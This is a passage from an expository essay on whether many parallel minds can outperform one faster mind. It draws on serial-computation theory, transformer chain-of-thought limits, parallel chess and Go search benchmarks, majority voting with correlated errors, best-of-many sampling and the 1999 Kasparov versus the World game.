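Factoring n would therefore remove the wait, and the sieving stage of factoring can be split almost perfectly among separate machines. A data center of minds that factored n could overtake a much faster mind that kept squaring. Nobody can do this today, because n has 616 digits, far more than any number of this kind that anyone has factored. Still, the puzzle shows that a long chain of steps may be necessary only for those who lack some piece of knowledge. Nobody has proved that the squarings are unavoidable without the factors, or even that repeated squaring is P-complete, so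 confidence in the puzzle rests on cryptographers having failed to find another way.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

AI companies have made most of their progress with hardware and models that do more computation in parallel. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that further progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and the prediction of physical systems, needs more successive steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if it is in the class NC, which means that circuits of feasible size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the input size. They call every other problem inherently serial and assume, as most of the field does, that some problems in P are inherently serial.

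The simplest example is Rule 110, which governs a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell is on in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbor is on now, unless it and both its neighbors are all on. A million processors can update a million cells at once. But researchers have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row, and that predicting a given cell many rows later is P-complete.

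Combining steps in pairs fails here because the tables grow too fast. Two steps together depend on five cells, so the table has 32 entries. Ten steps depend on 21 cells and need about two million entries. A hundred steps depend on 201 cells and would need more than 10⁶⁰ entries.

A very similar rule has an easy shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell is on if exactly one of its two neighbors was on in the previous step. After 1,024 steps, a cell is therefore on if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was on at the start. The same holds for every power of two, so a million steps take at most 20 jumps. It is hard to tell just by looking at the two rules which of them allows this.

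The argument about many-body mechanics, the motion of particles that push or hit each other, also depends on building a computer inside the problem. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of billiard balls. A ball on a path stands for 1, an empty path stands for 0, and collisions act as logic gates. Anyone who could always quickly predict where the balls will be could also quickly predict the output of any program.

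In sequential decision problems, each choice changes the situation the agent faces next. Liu and colleagues prove that certain specially constructed problems of this kind are inherently serial, even for an agent that only has to act approximately well. They also argue that judging a plan usually means simulating it step by step. Running a thousand simulations at once gives a more reliable average, but each one still takes just as long.

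These proofs concern the hardest cases, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Even if a problem is inherently serial in general, a parallel method may handle most of the instances people meet. In the billiards problem, for example, the hard cases are tables set up as computers, which are rare. An approximate answer may also be enough, as it is for researchers who estimate protein folding times from many short simulations.

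Evidence from practice is harder to interpret. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that when Google's Gemini solved planning puzzles correctly, its reasoning took about 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model simulates the plan step by step, and connects the result to the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. But a model that writes one token at a time would probably produce longer reasoning for longer plans even if the puzzles had a parallel shortcut, so the result is better evidence of how Gemini solves the puzzles than of whether a shortcut exists.

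### Transformers and chains of thought

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. A longer text gives each layer more to do at once but adds no layers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated how many simple operations can run one after another in one such pass. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the limit is 11,662 operations at the maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text adds at most 20 operations, because the model can sum over all the tokens in pairs, like the helpers adding long numbers. The true limit could be lower, since another circuit might compute the same results in fewer steps.

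Complexity theorists therefore model a single pass as a shallow circuit, which has the same number of layers however long the input is. The relevant class of circuits is called TC⁰. Its gates can take any number of inputs, and some of them output the majority value. Shallow circuits can add long numbers, but computer scientists believe they can't follow the five cups through an arbitrarily long list of moves. Merging moves in pairs takes more rounds as the list grows, but the number of layers stays fixed.

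A chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removes this limit. The model can write down the order of the cups after each move and read it in the next pass, so a thousand moves get at least a thousand passes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain depends on the length of the chain. If the number of intermediate tokens grows only as log n, where n is the length of the input, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. If it may grow as any fixed power of n, idealized transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These results describe what a model could do with the right weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that running a large model for that many passes would often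 be too expensive.

So a problem can be too serial for one pass of a transformer and still be easy for a group. The cups are one example, and finding out whether roads connect two towns is another. Both problems are in NC, so a data center of minds that exchange messages could solve them in a few rounds, but minds that never exchange intermediate results may not be able to. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the road problem, stated for abstract graphs, to argue that it can take exponentially many short chains of thought to match one long one.

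Older results left open whether a model without a chain fails on most inputs or only on a few hard ones. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach. If the usual beliefs about circuits are right, the ceiling for long lists of cup moves is no better than guessing. They also trained small transformers on a version with 60 possible outcomes. With a chain, the models were right at every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the finished chain and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to about one in 60. Models trained without a chain could solve short lists, and those with more layers could solve somewhat longer ones.

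He and colleagues also erased the chains of larger reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling a chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. These results show that the models read their answers from the chain. They are weaker evidence that the problems need a long chain, because a finished chain usually states the answer. When the researchers kept only the beginning of each chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

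Writing one token after another can also waste time. A model that evaluates a long arithmetic expression in a chain of thought does the operations one at a time, even though many of them are independent. In an example from *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025), this takes eleven steps, compared with three if the model does all the available operations at once. The length of the chain depends on the total number of operations (the work), when it could depend on the longest sequence of operations that must be done in order (the span).

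Diffusion models, which start with noise or blanks and refine the whole output over many rounds, don't always get around this limit. Liu and colleagues prove that if the answer has a fixed size and the network has learned its task almost perfectly, a fixed number of rounds already comes close to the final result. A fixed number of rounds through a fixed number of layers is still a shallow circuit, so such a model can't solve inherently serial problems, even with unlimited rounds.

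Svete and Sabharwal reach a different result for text models that can choose which blanks to fill next and have spare blanks for intermediate results. Such a model can do anything that a chain of thought can, with some overhead. It can simulate a machine with few states in about log n rounds, and it can solve exactly the problems in NC when the number of rounds is limited to a power of log n. If it has to fill the blanks in random order and predicts them perfectly, it can do no more than shallow circuits can. The two theorems are compatible because only one of them gives the model room to store its progress. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (2025) likewise finds that, with a chain of thought, such models need only the smallest possible number of successive steps. For the road problem, *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) puts this number at about log n,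 compared with about n for a model that writes token by token. None of these results shortens an inherently serial problem, because its span is long.

### Trying every possibility

Other problems are hard because there are too many possibilities to try. Someone who has to set k switches correctly, and learns only whether the whole combination is right, faces 2ᵏ combinations. A mind that tries a million combinations a second can get through all the settings of 36 switches in a day. A million such minds can divide the combinations among themselves and handle 20 more switches, for a total of 56, because a million is about 2²⁰. One mind running a million times faster can also handle 56. Each combination can be tested separately, so a faster mind has no advantage over more minds, and neither helps much. With 100 switches, either would need about 40 billion years.

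A better method can save far more time than adding minds. Suppose the task is to choose, from 60 weights, a set that adds up exactly to a given total. There are about 10¹⁸ possible sets. At a million sets a second, one mind would need 36,500 years to try them all, and a million minds would need 13 days. But one mind could split the weights into two groups of 30 and list the roughly one billion totals that each group can produce, in order of size. It could then go up one list and down the other, looking for two entries that add up to the target. At a million steps a second, this would take a few hours, provided the mind has room to store the lists.

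Liu and colleagues exclude such problems from their hypothesis for this reason. When the only known methods take an exponential number of steps, the obstacle is the amount of work, and the order of the steps hardly matters. A chess program also faces an exponentially growing number of possibilities, but it can use what it finds on one line of play to skip others, which makes the search harder to divide.

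### Ordinary thinking

Theorems about growing inputs don't show at what size a real task becomes difficult. One result about transformers requires no unproved assumptions, but Kurtulush (2026) calculates in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that, for the models in the study, the result guarantees failure only for prompts of at least 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, which is longer than any prompt could be.

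The limit on dependent steps seems to matter much earlier in practice. Kurtulush tested three fairly small models with and without written reasoning. On grade-school mathematics problems with two to eight steps, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 23% when answering directly and 91% with written reasoning. On multiple-choice science questions it scored 90.5% either way. Direct answers became less accurate as the number of dependent steps increased, while answers with written reasoning barely did. However, the tasks were sorted only roughly by depth, and a language model asked to check the labels used for sorting often disagreed with them. The models may also have seen some of the science questions in training.

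These failures occur when a mind has to answer without writing out its work, and a data center would let its minds write. But more steps don't automatically help. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cites several studies in which models that kept revising an answer did no better than models that made separate attempts, and attributes this to the revising models returning to the same answers.

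How much people, or simulated minds like them, can work in parallel depends largely on how much information one stage of thinking must pass to the next. A mathematician who needs a lemma, an intermediate result, can assume it and work on the rest of the proof while a colleague tries to prove it, because only one sentence has to pass between them. If they don't know which of two versions of the lemma is true, a third person can start from the other version. About a million minds could cover every combination of 20 yes-or-no uncertainties this way, though all but one would be working from wrong assumptions. Chapter ten of a novel, by contrast, may depend on hundreds of details in the first nine. Nobody can write a version for every combination of those, so its author has to wait unless the group first agrees on an outline that settles the details that matter.

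## Chess and Go programs: more processors, longer thinking and better search

A programmer can make a chess program stronger by giving it more time, more processors or a better method, and can measure how much each one helps by running a few thousand games. Few other kinds of thinking allow such a direct comparison.

### Looking ahead and pruning

A chess program looks at each move it could make, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on down to a chosen depth. Depth is measured in plies, and one ply is a single move by one player. The possibilities form a tree. The program scores each position at the bottom and then works back up, giving a position the lowest score the opponent can force if the opponent is to move, or the highest score the program can force if the program is to move.

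Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35. Searching six plies ahead therefore leads to about 1.84 billion (35⁶) final positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of them and still gets the same answer.

Suppose the program has examined every reply to move A and found that it will be at least two pawns ahead. It turns to move B and finds that the opponent's first reply wins a knight. B is therefore worse than A, because the opponent can always choose that reply, and the program drops B without examining the other 34. The same reasoning applies at every level of the tree. Alpha and beta are the scores that the two sides can already be sure of, and the program abandons a position as soon as it finds that one side would never allow it.

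The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had started with B, it would have had nothing to compare B with. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Alpha Beta*, a program that always searched worse moves before better ones could skip nothing at all. With W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, a program that always tries the best move first has to examine only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

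final positions, where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and then down. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that this is the minimum. For 35 moves and six plies it is 35³ + 35³ − 1, or 85,749.

The formula adds up the positions that two proofs must cover. The first proof shows that the program can get at least a certain score. It needs only one good move at each of the program's three turns, but it has to cover every reply, which makes 35³ positions. The second shows that the program can't get more. It needs only one good reply at each of the opponent's turns, but it has to cover every move the program could try, which makes another 35³. The line in which both sides play their best moves belongs to both proofs, so the formula subtracts one to avoid counting it twice.

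The pruned tree is about 21,000 times smaller than the full one, so 21,000 processors dividing up the full tree would be only about as fast as one processor that pruned perfectly.

### Why the first move has to come first

Pruning makes part of the search sequential, because the program must score the first move before it can use that score to dismiss the others. With perfect move ordering, one processor examines 44,099 positions to find the value of the first move. It examines only 1,225 for each of the other 34 moves, because it only has to show that the move is no better than the first.

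If 35 processors start on the 35 moves at the same time, none has a score to compare against, so each has to examine 44,099 positions. Together they do 18 times as much work as one processor working alone, but are less than twice as fast. If 34 of them wait until the first move has a score, they do no extra work but are idle for nearly the whole search, and the speed-up is again about 1.9.

To do better, the processors have to share the search of the first move as well. They can treat it the same way, starting with the best reply, and so on down to the bottom of the tree. This gives seven stages of 1, 34, 34, 1,190, 1,190, 41,650 and 41,650 positions. Each stage needs a score from the one before, but any number of processors can divide the positions within a stage. A thousand processors would finish in the time one processor takes to search 91 positions, a speed-up of more than 900.

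So with perfect ordering the span is tiny compared with the work, and the queue does little harm. But real programs have to guess which move is best. *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* distinguishes positions where one good move makes it unnecessary to search the others from positions where the program has to find an answer to every move. Processors should search the moves one at a time in the first kind and divide them up in the second. A program that mistakes one kind for the other either leaves processors idle or has them search moves that don't matter.

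### Waiting for the first branch, or not waiting

*Parallelism in alpha-beta search* (Finkel and Fishburn, 1982) presented a model that predicted a speed-up of at least the order of the square root of the number of processors, or about tenfold for a hundred processors. Later programs did better by choosing more carefully when to share work among processors.

The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Young Brothers Wait Concept* describes a rule that Rainer Feldmann and colleagues introduced in 1986. In every position, the program must finish searching the first move before other processors may start on the rest. If the first move is good enough to end the search of that position, searching the others would have been a waste of time. The programmer Robert Hyatt estimated that when some move can end the search, the first one tried does so more than 90% of the time.

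Feldmann and colleagues reported a speed-up of about 11 on 16 processors. Jonathan Schaeffer, who also worked on parallel chess, objected that such a figure depends on how good the one-processor version is. If that version prunes badly, extra processors may find good moves early by luck and inflate the speed-up. Feldmann and colleagues agreed that the comparison should be with the best one-processor program. The same standard is fair whenever a group is compared with a single worker.

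Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 480 special chess chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if an existing kind of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, measured how well the chips worked together. With 24 chips, the search sped up about 7 times in positions with many forcing moves and about 18 times in quieter ones, a parallel efficiency (speed-up divided by number of chips) of about 30% and 75%. Rougher measurements of the full machine put its efficiency at about 8% and 12%, so the 480 chips searched about as effectively as a single chip running 40 to 60 times faster.

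Many current programs hardly divide the work among processors at all. As the Chessprogramming Wiki describes the method, every processor searches the same tree from the current position, and the processors communicate only through the transposition table, a shared memory of positions already searched and their scores. Chess programs need such a table anyway, since different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Small differences in timing lead the processors to different parts of the tree, and the main processor can skip whatever it finds in the table.

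This sounds wasteful, and the method had a reputation for gaining little even from a second processor. Programmers later improved it by starting the threads (streams of work that run on separate processor cores) at different search depths, so that their searches don't have to diverge by chance. A contributor to *Lazy SMP*, a discussion on the chess programming forum TalkChess, considers this the main new idea in the version called Lazy SMP.

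According to a contributor to another discussion, *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments*, the program Stockfish used to beat its rival Komodo on one core but lose badly to it on 16 to 32 cores. At the time, Stockfish waited for the first branch, while Komodo used the loose method. After Stockfish adopted the loose method, it won on many cores as well. Other changes to the programs between championships may also have affected the results, and another programmer in the discussion still got better results from waiting. But avoiding all duplicate work is apparently not always worth the time processors spend waiting.

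### Stockfish with more threads or more time

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points means 76%.

The Stockfish project has directly compared using more threads with allowing more time. Its collection of test results, *Useful data*, includes matches between eight threads and one thread, both with equal time and with eight times as much time for the single thread. The times below are for a whole game, and each side also got a small time bonus for every move.

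| Player | Opponent | Elo difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 threads, 60 seconds | 1 thread, 60 seconds | +179 |
| 1 thread, 480 seconds | 1 thread, 60 seconds | +218 |
| 8 threads, 10 seconds | 1 thread, 10 seconds | +327 |
| 8 threads, 10 seconds | 1 thread, 80 seconds | −66 |

*Useful data* divides 179 by 218 and calls the result an efficiency of 82%. This is the share of the Elo gain that the threads achieve, which is larger than their share of the speed. Eight times as much time is three doublings, worth about 73 points each. A gain of 179 points is then worth about 2.46 doublings, and eight threads play like one thread that is 5.5 times faster. The shorter games give 5.6 by the same calculation. (The true figures are probably a little lower, because the first doubling usually adds more than the third.)

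With two threads, the loss compared with doubling the thinking time is barely measurable. In *Stockfish 8*, a forum discussion of an older version of the program, two threads came out 6 points behind one thread with double the time, with a margin of error of 5. One contributor calculated from this that two threads were worth 1.91 times the speed of one.

The tests with eight threads are also fairly old. According to a contributor to *SMP SF Formula*, the test with longer games was run before Stockfish began to score positions with a neural network in 2020. A newer set of tests in *Useful data* goes up to 64 threads and counts positions instead of seconds. For each number of threads, the testers found how many positions the threads had to examine in total to play as well as one thread. When the single thread had 240 million positions for a game, plus 2.4 million for each move, 64 threads needed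 about twice as many. The 64 threads would therefore match one thread running about 32 times faster if the hardware could run them all at full speed, which it often can't.

The threads wasted less work when they had more positions to search. The testers extended their curves to the much longer games of computer championships and predicted an efficiency of 80% or more, even with over 300 threads. This extrapolation goes far beyond their measurements, and they call it a "leap of faith".

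Forum users have often found smaller benefits. In *Calculate Elo increased based on having 8, 16 or 32 cores*, lkaufman wrote that the gain drops sharply beyond 16 threads, though the results came from very fast games and older programs. Draws may explain part of such a drop, because strong programs draw most of their games, which leaves little room for any improvement to show up as Elo. A contributor to *SMP SF Formula* suggests checking whether extra time also brings smaller gains. If it does, the draws are responsible, and if it doesn't, the threads are interfering with each other. Comparing extra threads with extra time corrects for draws, because they affect both.

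### Better chess programs on the same hardware

Stockfish 17 came out in 2024, about three years after Stockfish 14. In 10-second games, testers had to give the older version about six times as much time to make the two equal. For 60-second games, they estimated that it would need 16 times as much. That estimate is an extrapolation, since the longest test gave Stockfish 14 only eight times as much time, and Stockfish 17 still led by 46 points from one set of openings and 7 from another. If the estimate is right, Stockfish 14 would need more than 16 threads to match Stockfish 17 running on one thread in 60-second games.

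Some of the improvement comes from searching fewer moves. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 searches about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49. But Stockfish 17 skips more moves at a given depth, so the two searches are not equally thorough. Only games can show which program is stronger.

Adding processors is an inefficient way to see further ahead, because two more plies multiply the work by 35 even with perfect pruning. Marsland gives an example where a slightly deeper search doesn't help. A program is about to lose its queen but can delay the loss by giving up a pawn, and then another. If four such sacrifices push the loss of the queen beyond the depth of the search, the program evaluates the position as if the four pawns had saved the queen. Programmers reduce such mistakes by making the program search further whenever captures or checks are pending,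 which takes much less computation than searching the whole tree more deeply.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search worked poorly for Go, which has far more moves in a typical position than chess and no simple way to score a position, such as counting pieces. From 2006, Go programs improved quickly with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on moves that have done well so far.

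The program repeats four steps thousands of times. First, it follows promising moves from the current position to the edge of the tree it has built. Second, it adds a new position there. Third, it estimates who is winning from that position, which early programs did by playing random moves to the end of the game. Fourth, it adds the result to the records of all the moves that led there. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

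To decide which move to follow, early programs added a bonus for moves they had tried less often. A common rule chooses the move with the highest value of

average result + √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of tries in this position and n is the number for the move in question. Suppose the program has tried move A 60 times and won 55% of the games, B 30 times and won 50%, and C 10 times and won 40%. The values are 0.83 for A, 0.89 for B and 1.08 for C. The program tries C next, because ten games are too few to rule it out.

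Each choice uses the results of all earlier ones, so this method also has to make its choices in order. Programmers have found three main ways around this. In one, several processors play random games from the same new position, which gives a better estimate of that position but doesn't make the tree grow any faster. In another, each processor builds its own tree, and the program adds up their records at the end. The processors then hardly need to communicate, but each has to repeat work the others have already done.

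In the third approach, all threads share one tree. If eight threads chose at the same moment in the example, they would all choose C. To prevent this, each thread records a loss for the move it is about to try, then replaces it with the real result. The first four threads still choose C, but the temporary losses lower its value to 0.86, so the fifth thread chooses B. A single thread eight times faster would know the first result before making its second choice. Threads sharing a tree must rely on assumed losses instead, which matters less when each thread does only a small part of the search.

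### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. It combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks, one of which suggested likely moves while another estimated the chance of winning. One version ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and 8 GPUs (the graphics chips that ran the networks). A distributed version used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs across many machines.

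With 22 times as many GPUs, the distributed version won 77% of its games against the single machine, a lead of about 210 Elo points. Silver and colleagues also tested a version with 280 GPUs, at two seconds a move, and rated it only 28 points above the one with 176. These results reflect both the computation lost in coordination and the diminishing gains from longer thinking, which occur even on one machine. To separate the two effects, the distributed version would have to play a single machine that had 22 times as long for each move, as in the Stockfish tests.

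AlphaGo Zero, which the same group presented in 2017, was better at choosing moves and evaluating positions, and it needed much less hardware to play. It used one network for both tasks and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older version used 48 TPUs across many machines.

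A larger network, trained for 40 days, was stronger still. Silver and colleagues also rated this network without search, when it played the move it gave the highest probability.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distributed AlphaGo of 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | one evaluation per move | 3,055 |
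| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as the 2015 version, which used 176 GPUs. Adding search raised its rating by more than 2,000 points, so search was still valuable even with a network this strong.

The 100 wins show that better judgment can outweigh twelve times as many chips during play. Developing that judgment took three days of training, in which AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself on a large amount of hardware. Many of those games could run at once, but later games depended on what the network had learned from earlier ones.

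### Training or searching in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search better training can replace in Hex, a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He used AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method. During training, the program uses tree search to find better moves than the network would choose by itself, then adjusts the network to choose those moves directly.

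Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. On the largest board, he also varied the number of positions each network could search per move. With ten times as much training computation, a network could play as well with about one-fifteenth as much search, for example four positions per move instead of 60. More training can replace search in this way until the network searches only one position per move.

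This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The program is trained once but searches at every move, so it may be better to search more for a single important game, while a program that will play millions of games should train more.

Jones also noticed that a player with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. With two draws against one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that Hex players may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional in size to their computation, but says the match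 could be a coincidence.

If playing strength really worked like this, many slow players pooling their draws would be as good as one fast player, since no draw depends on another. But the fit is not exact. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) describes strength as proportional to a power of the computation and estimates a power of roughly 1.3 from Jones's data, whereas random draws would give 1. At 1.3, a player with twice its opponent's computation would win about 71% of games. Jones also counted only total computation, so his measurements don't show how many of the steps had to wait for earlier ones.

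### How games differ from other thinking

A game program contains the exact rules, so it can work out where a move leads without an experiment. It can also score a position in a small fraction of a second, and the final result provides a check on those scores. Someone halfway through a proof has no comparable score for judging whether the approach will work.

Stockfish's threads communicate almost perfectly. An entry in their shared table takes up only a few bytes, and any thread can read it almost at once and use it without explanation. Simulated minds would have to exchange messages and decide whether to trust them. An efficiency of 50% with 64 minds is therefore probably optimistic for a problem whose parts depend on each other as much as those of a chess search. Tasks with independent parts, such as checking unrelated translations, are much easier to divide.

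Stockfish's threads are also more like parts of an integrated system than like a data center of separate minds, because they run the same code, score positions in the same way and share one memory. Crowds of human players, who have to argue and vote on each move, are a closer comparison to such a data center.

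## Pooling many separate answers

Players who argue and vote on every move need some organization. A data center can use its minds more simply by giving them all the same question, having each work independently, and combining their answers. No mind has to wait for another, so the whole job takes little longer than a single answer.

### Majority votes

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each mind has a 60% chance of picking the right one. If three minds choose independently, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 minds this rises to 75%, and with 101 to about 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785.

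A vote strengthens whatever tendency the voters have. If each of the 101 minds is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more minds lowers that percentage further.

When each mind is only slightly better than chance, a majority vote needs a very large group to be reliable. Among 101 minds that are each right 60% of the time, the number of right votes averages about 61 and typically varies by about 5, so it rarely drops to 50. The average lead of right votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to the group's size, but the variation grows only with the square root. Minds that are right 51% of the time have a tenth of the advantage over chance, so they need about a hundred times as many voters, about 10,500, to reach 98% accuracy. With 101 such minds, the majority is right only 58% of the time.

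When there are many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. If 30% of the minds get a calculation right and no more than 10% make any one mistake, a large group will almost always choose the right answer. But if 35% make the same mistake, a thousand minds will choose that wrong answer about 97% of the time.

A single mind running N times faster could also answer the question N times and count the votes, if it could forget each answer before starting the next. So voting gives the group no advantage over such a mind.

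### Errors that the minds share

Condorcet's calculation assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently. Averages show most clearly what happens when they don't. Suppose each mind estimates a number, and its error has variance v, which is the average squared error if the estimates are right on average. Let r be the correlation between any two minds' errors. We can then split each error into a part that all the minds share, with variance rv, and a part of the mind's own, with variance (1 − r)v. Averaging N estimates leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the rest by N, so the average has variance

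rv + (1 − r)v/N

The variance of the average never falls below rv. Averaging the answers of n independent minds would give a variance of v/n, which equals rv when n is 1/r. So averaging answers from any number of minds with correlation r reduces the variance no more than averaging answers from 1/r independent ones. If r is 0.1, a hundred minds are equivalent to about 9.2 independent minds, and a million to just under 10.

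The correlation between votes does not by itself determine how accurate a majority vote will be. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a model in which all the minds give the same answer with probability r, which is also the correlation between their votes, and otherwise vote independently. If each mind is right 60% of the time and r is one third, the majority of an unlimited number of minds is right 87% of the time. Now suppose each mind is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. Each mind is still right 60% of the time on average, and the correlation is still one third. But the majority of an unlimited number now gets every trick question wrong and every other question right, so it is right only 67% of the time, barely better than three independent voters.

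Copies of one mind are probably closer to the second case. Copies that start in exactly the same state and get the same question will give the same answer, so a thousand of them are no more useful than one. Some randomness in their thinking, or different notes to read, makes their answers differ, and a vote can then remove occasional slips. It can't remove a misconception, because as the number of copies grows, the vote settles on whatever answer that mind gives most often.

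Using different minds helps only if they make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

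It can therefore be worth including less accurate minds. Suppose copies of a good mind have errors with variance v and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average stays above 0.5v, however many copies there are. The average of four worse minds, each with variance 2v but with independent errors, has a variance of exactly 0.5v.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

A vote fails if most minds get the answer wrong. For some problems, though, one success is enough because others can easily check the answer. Anyone can multiply two proposed factors to see whether they give the right number, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

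Best-of-many means drawing many independent attempts and keeping one that passes such a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is about 63%. With 3,000 attempts, it is 95%. A vote among the same minds would almost certainly fail unless the wrong answers were scattered extremely widely.

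The checker has to be very accurate when successes are rare. If one attempt in a thousand is right and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand, about half of the answers it accepts are right. If it wrongly accepts one in a hundred, only about 9% are. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer more trustworthy. This limits the method for essays, forecasts and business plans, which have no easy and reliable check.

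The formula also assumes that p is the same for every problem. If p is 0.002 for half of the problems and zero for the other half, the average is still 0.001, but a thousand attempts will solve only 43% of the problems. Solving any in the second half would require a better mind, or at least a different one.

A fast single mind can make the same attempts one after another, learning from each failure and stopping when one succeeds. A mathematician who knows why 20 approaches failed usually has a better chance with the next one than a colleague starting from nothing, though failures can also leave someone stuck in one way of looking at a problem.

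### Two chess matches against the public

On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against the World, a team whose moves anyone could vote on. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999), by Irina Krush, one of the World's four coaches, Kasparov moved every other day. After each of his moves, the coaches, aged 14 to 19, each recommended a reply. The public then had 18 hours to vote, and the World played the move with the most votes. More than 50,000 people took part over four months, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move.

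*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that 90 to 95% of the voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The other voters met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts. The five thousand votes therefore contained far fewer separate opinions.

The World played better than almost anyone had expected, and Kasparov said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the World played better than any of its members could have alone. One of the voters commented under the essay that he could not understand how this was possible. If uninformed people in effect choose at random between the coaches' moves, they shouldn't play better than the coaches.

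Another commenter pointed out that foolish votes scatter across many moves. In a position with 30 possible moves, if half of the voters choose at random and the other half divide evenly between two good moves, each bad move gets under 2% of the vote and each good one about 27%. On one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, and they did no harm. The scattering explains how the crowd avoided blunders, but not how it found moves the coaches might have missed.

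Nielsen attributes this to organization. Krush, who was 15, read the bulletin board, corresponded with strong players, and kept a public tree of possible moves and the best known replies. People could see which ideas others had already refuted, much as Stockfish's threads use their shared table. The World followed all of her recommendations from move 10 to move 50, sometimes against the advice of the other three coaches. In an earlier game, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet crowd that had much weaker ways to coordinate.

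Some of the World's members ran chess programs on many computers to analyze positions, and Kasparov had programs and human assistants. He also read the World's public discussion, so he often knew what his opponents were planning.

Kasparov won after 62 moves. The Los Angeles Times' *Chess Team Quits Kasparov Internet Game* reported that more than half of the voters had chosen to resign. The World made its fatal mistake on move 54, as Marko and Haworth concluded in 1999. The mistake came from the organized analysts rather than the crowd, since Krush and the bulletin board had recommended the move. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested one that would have kept the draw. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) instead attributes the defeat to the voting system, because the voters did not follow the key players' best advice at a key moment. That moment was probably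 move 58, when e-mail trouble delayed Krush's recommendation and a different move won by 49% to 44%, but databases that solve such endgames completely have since shown that the World was already lost by then.

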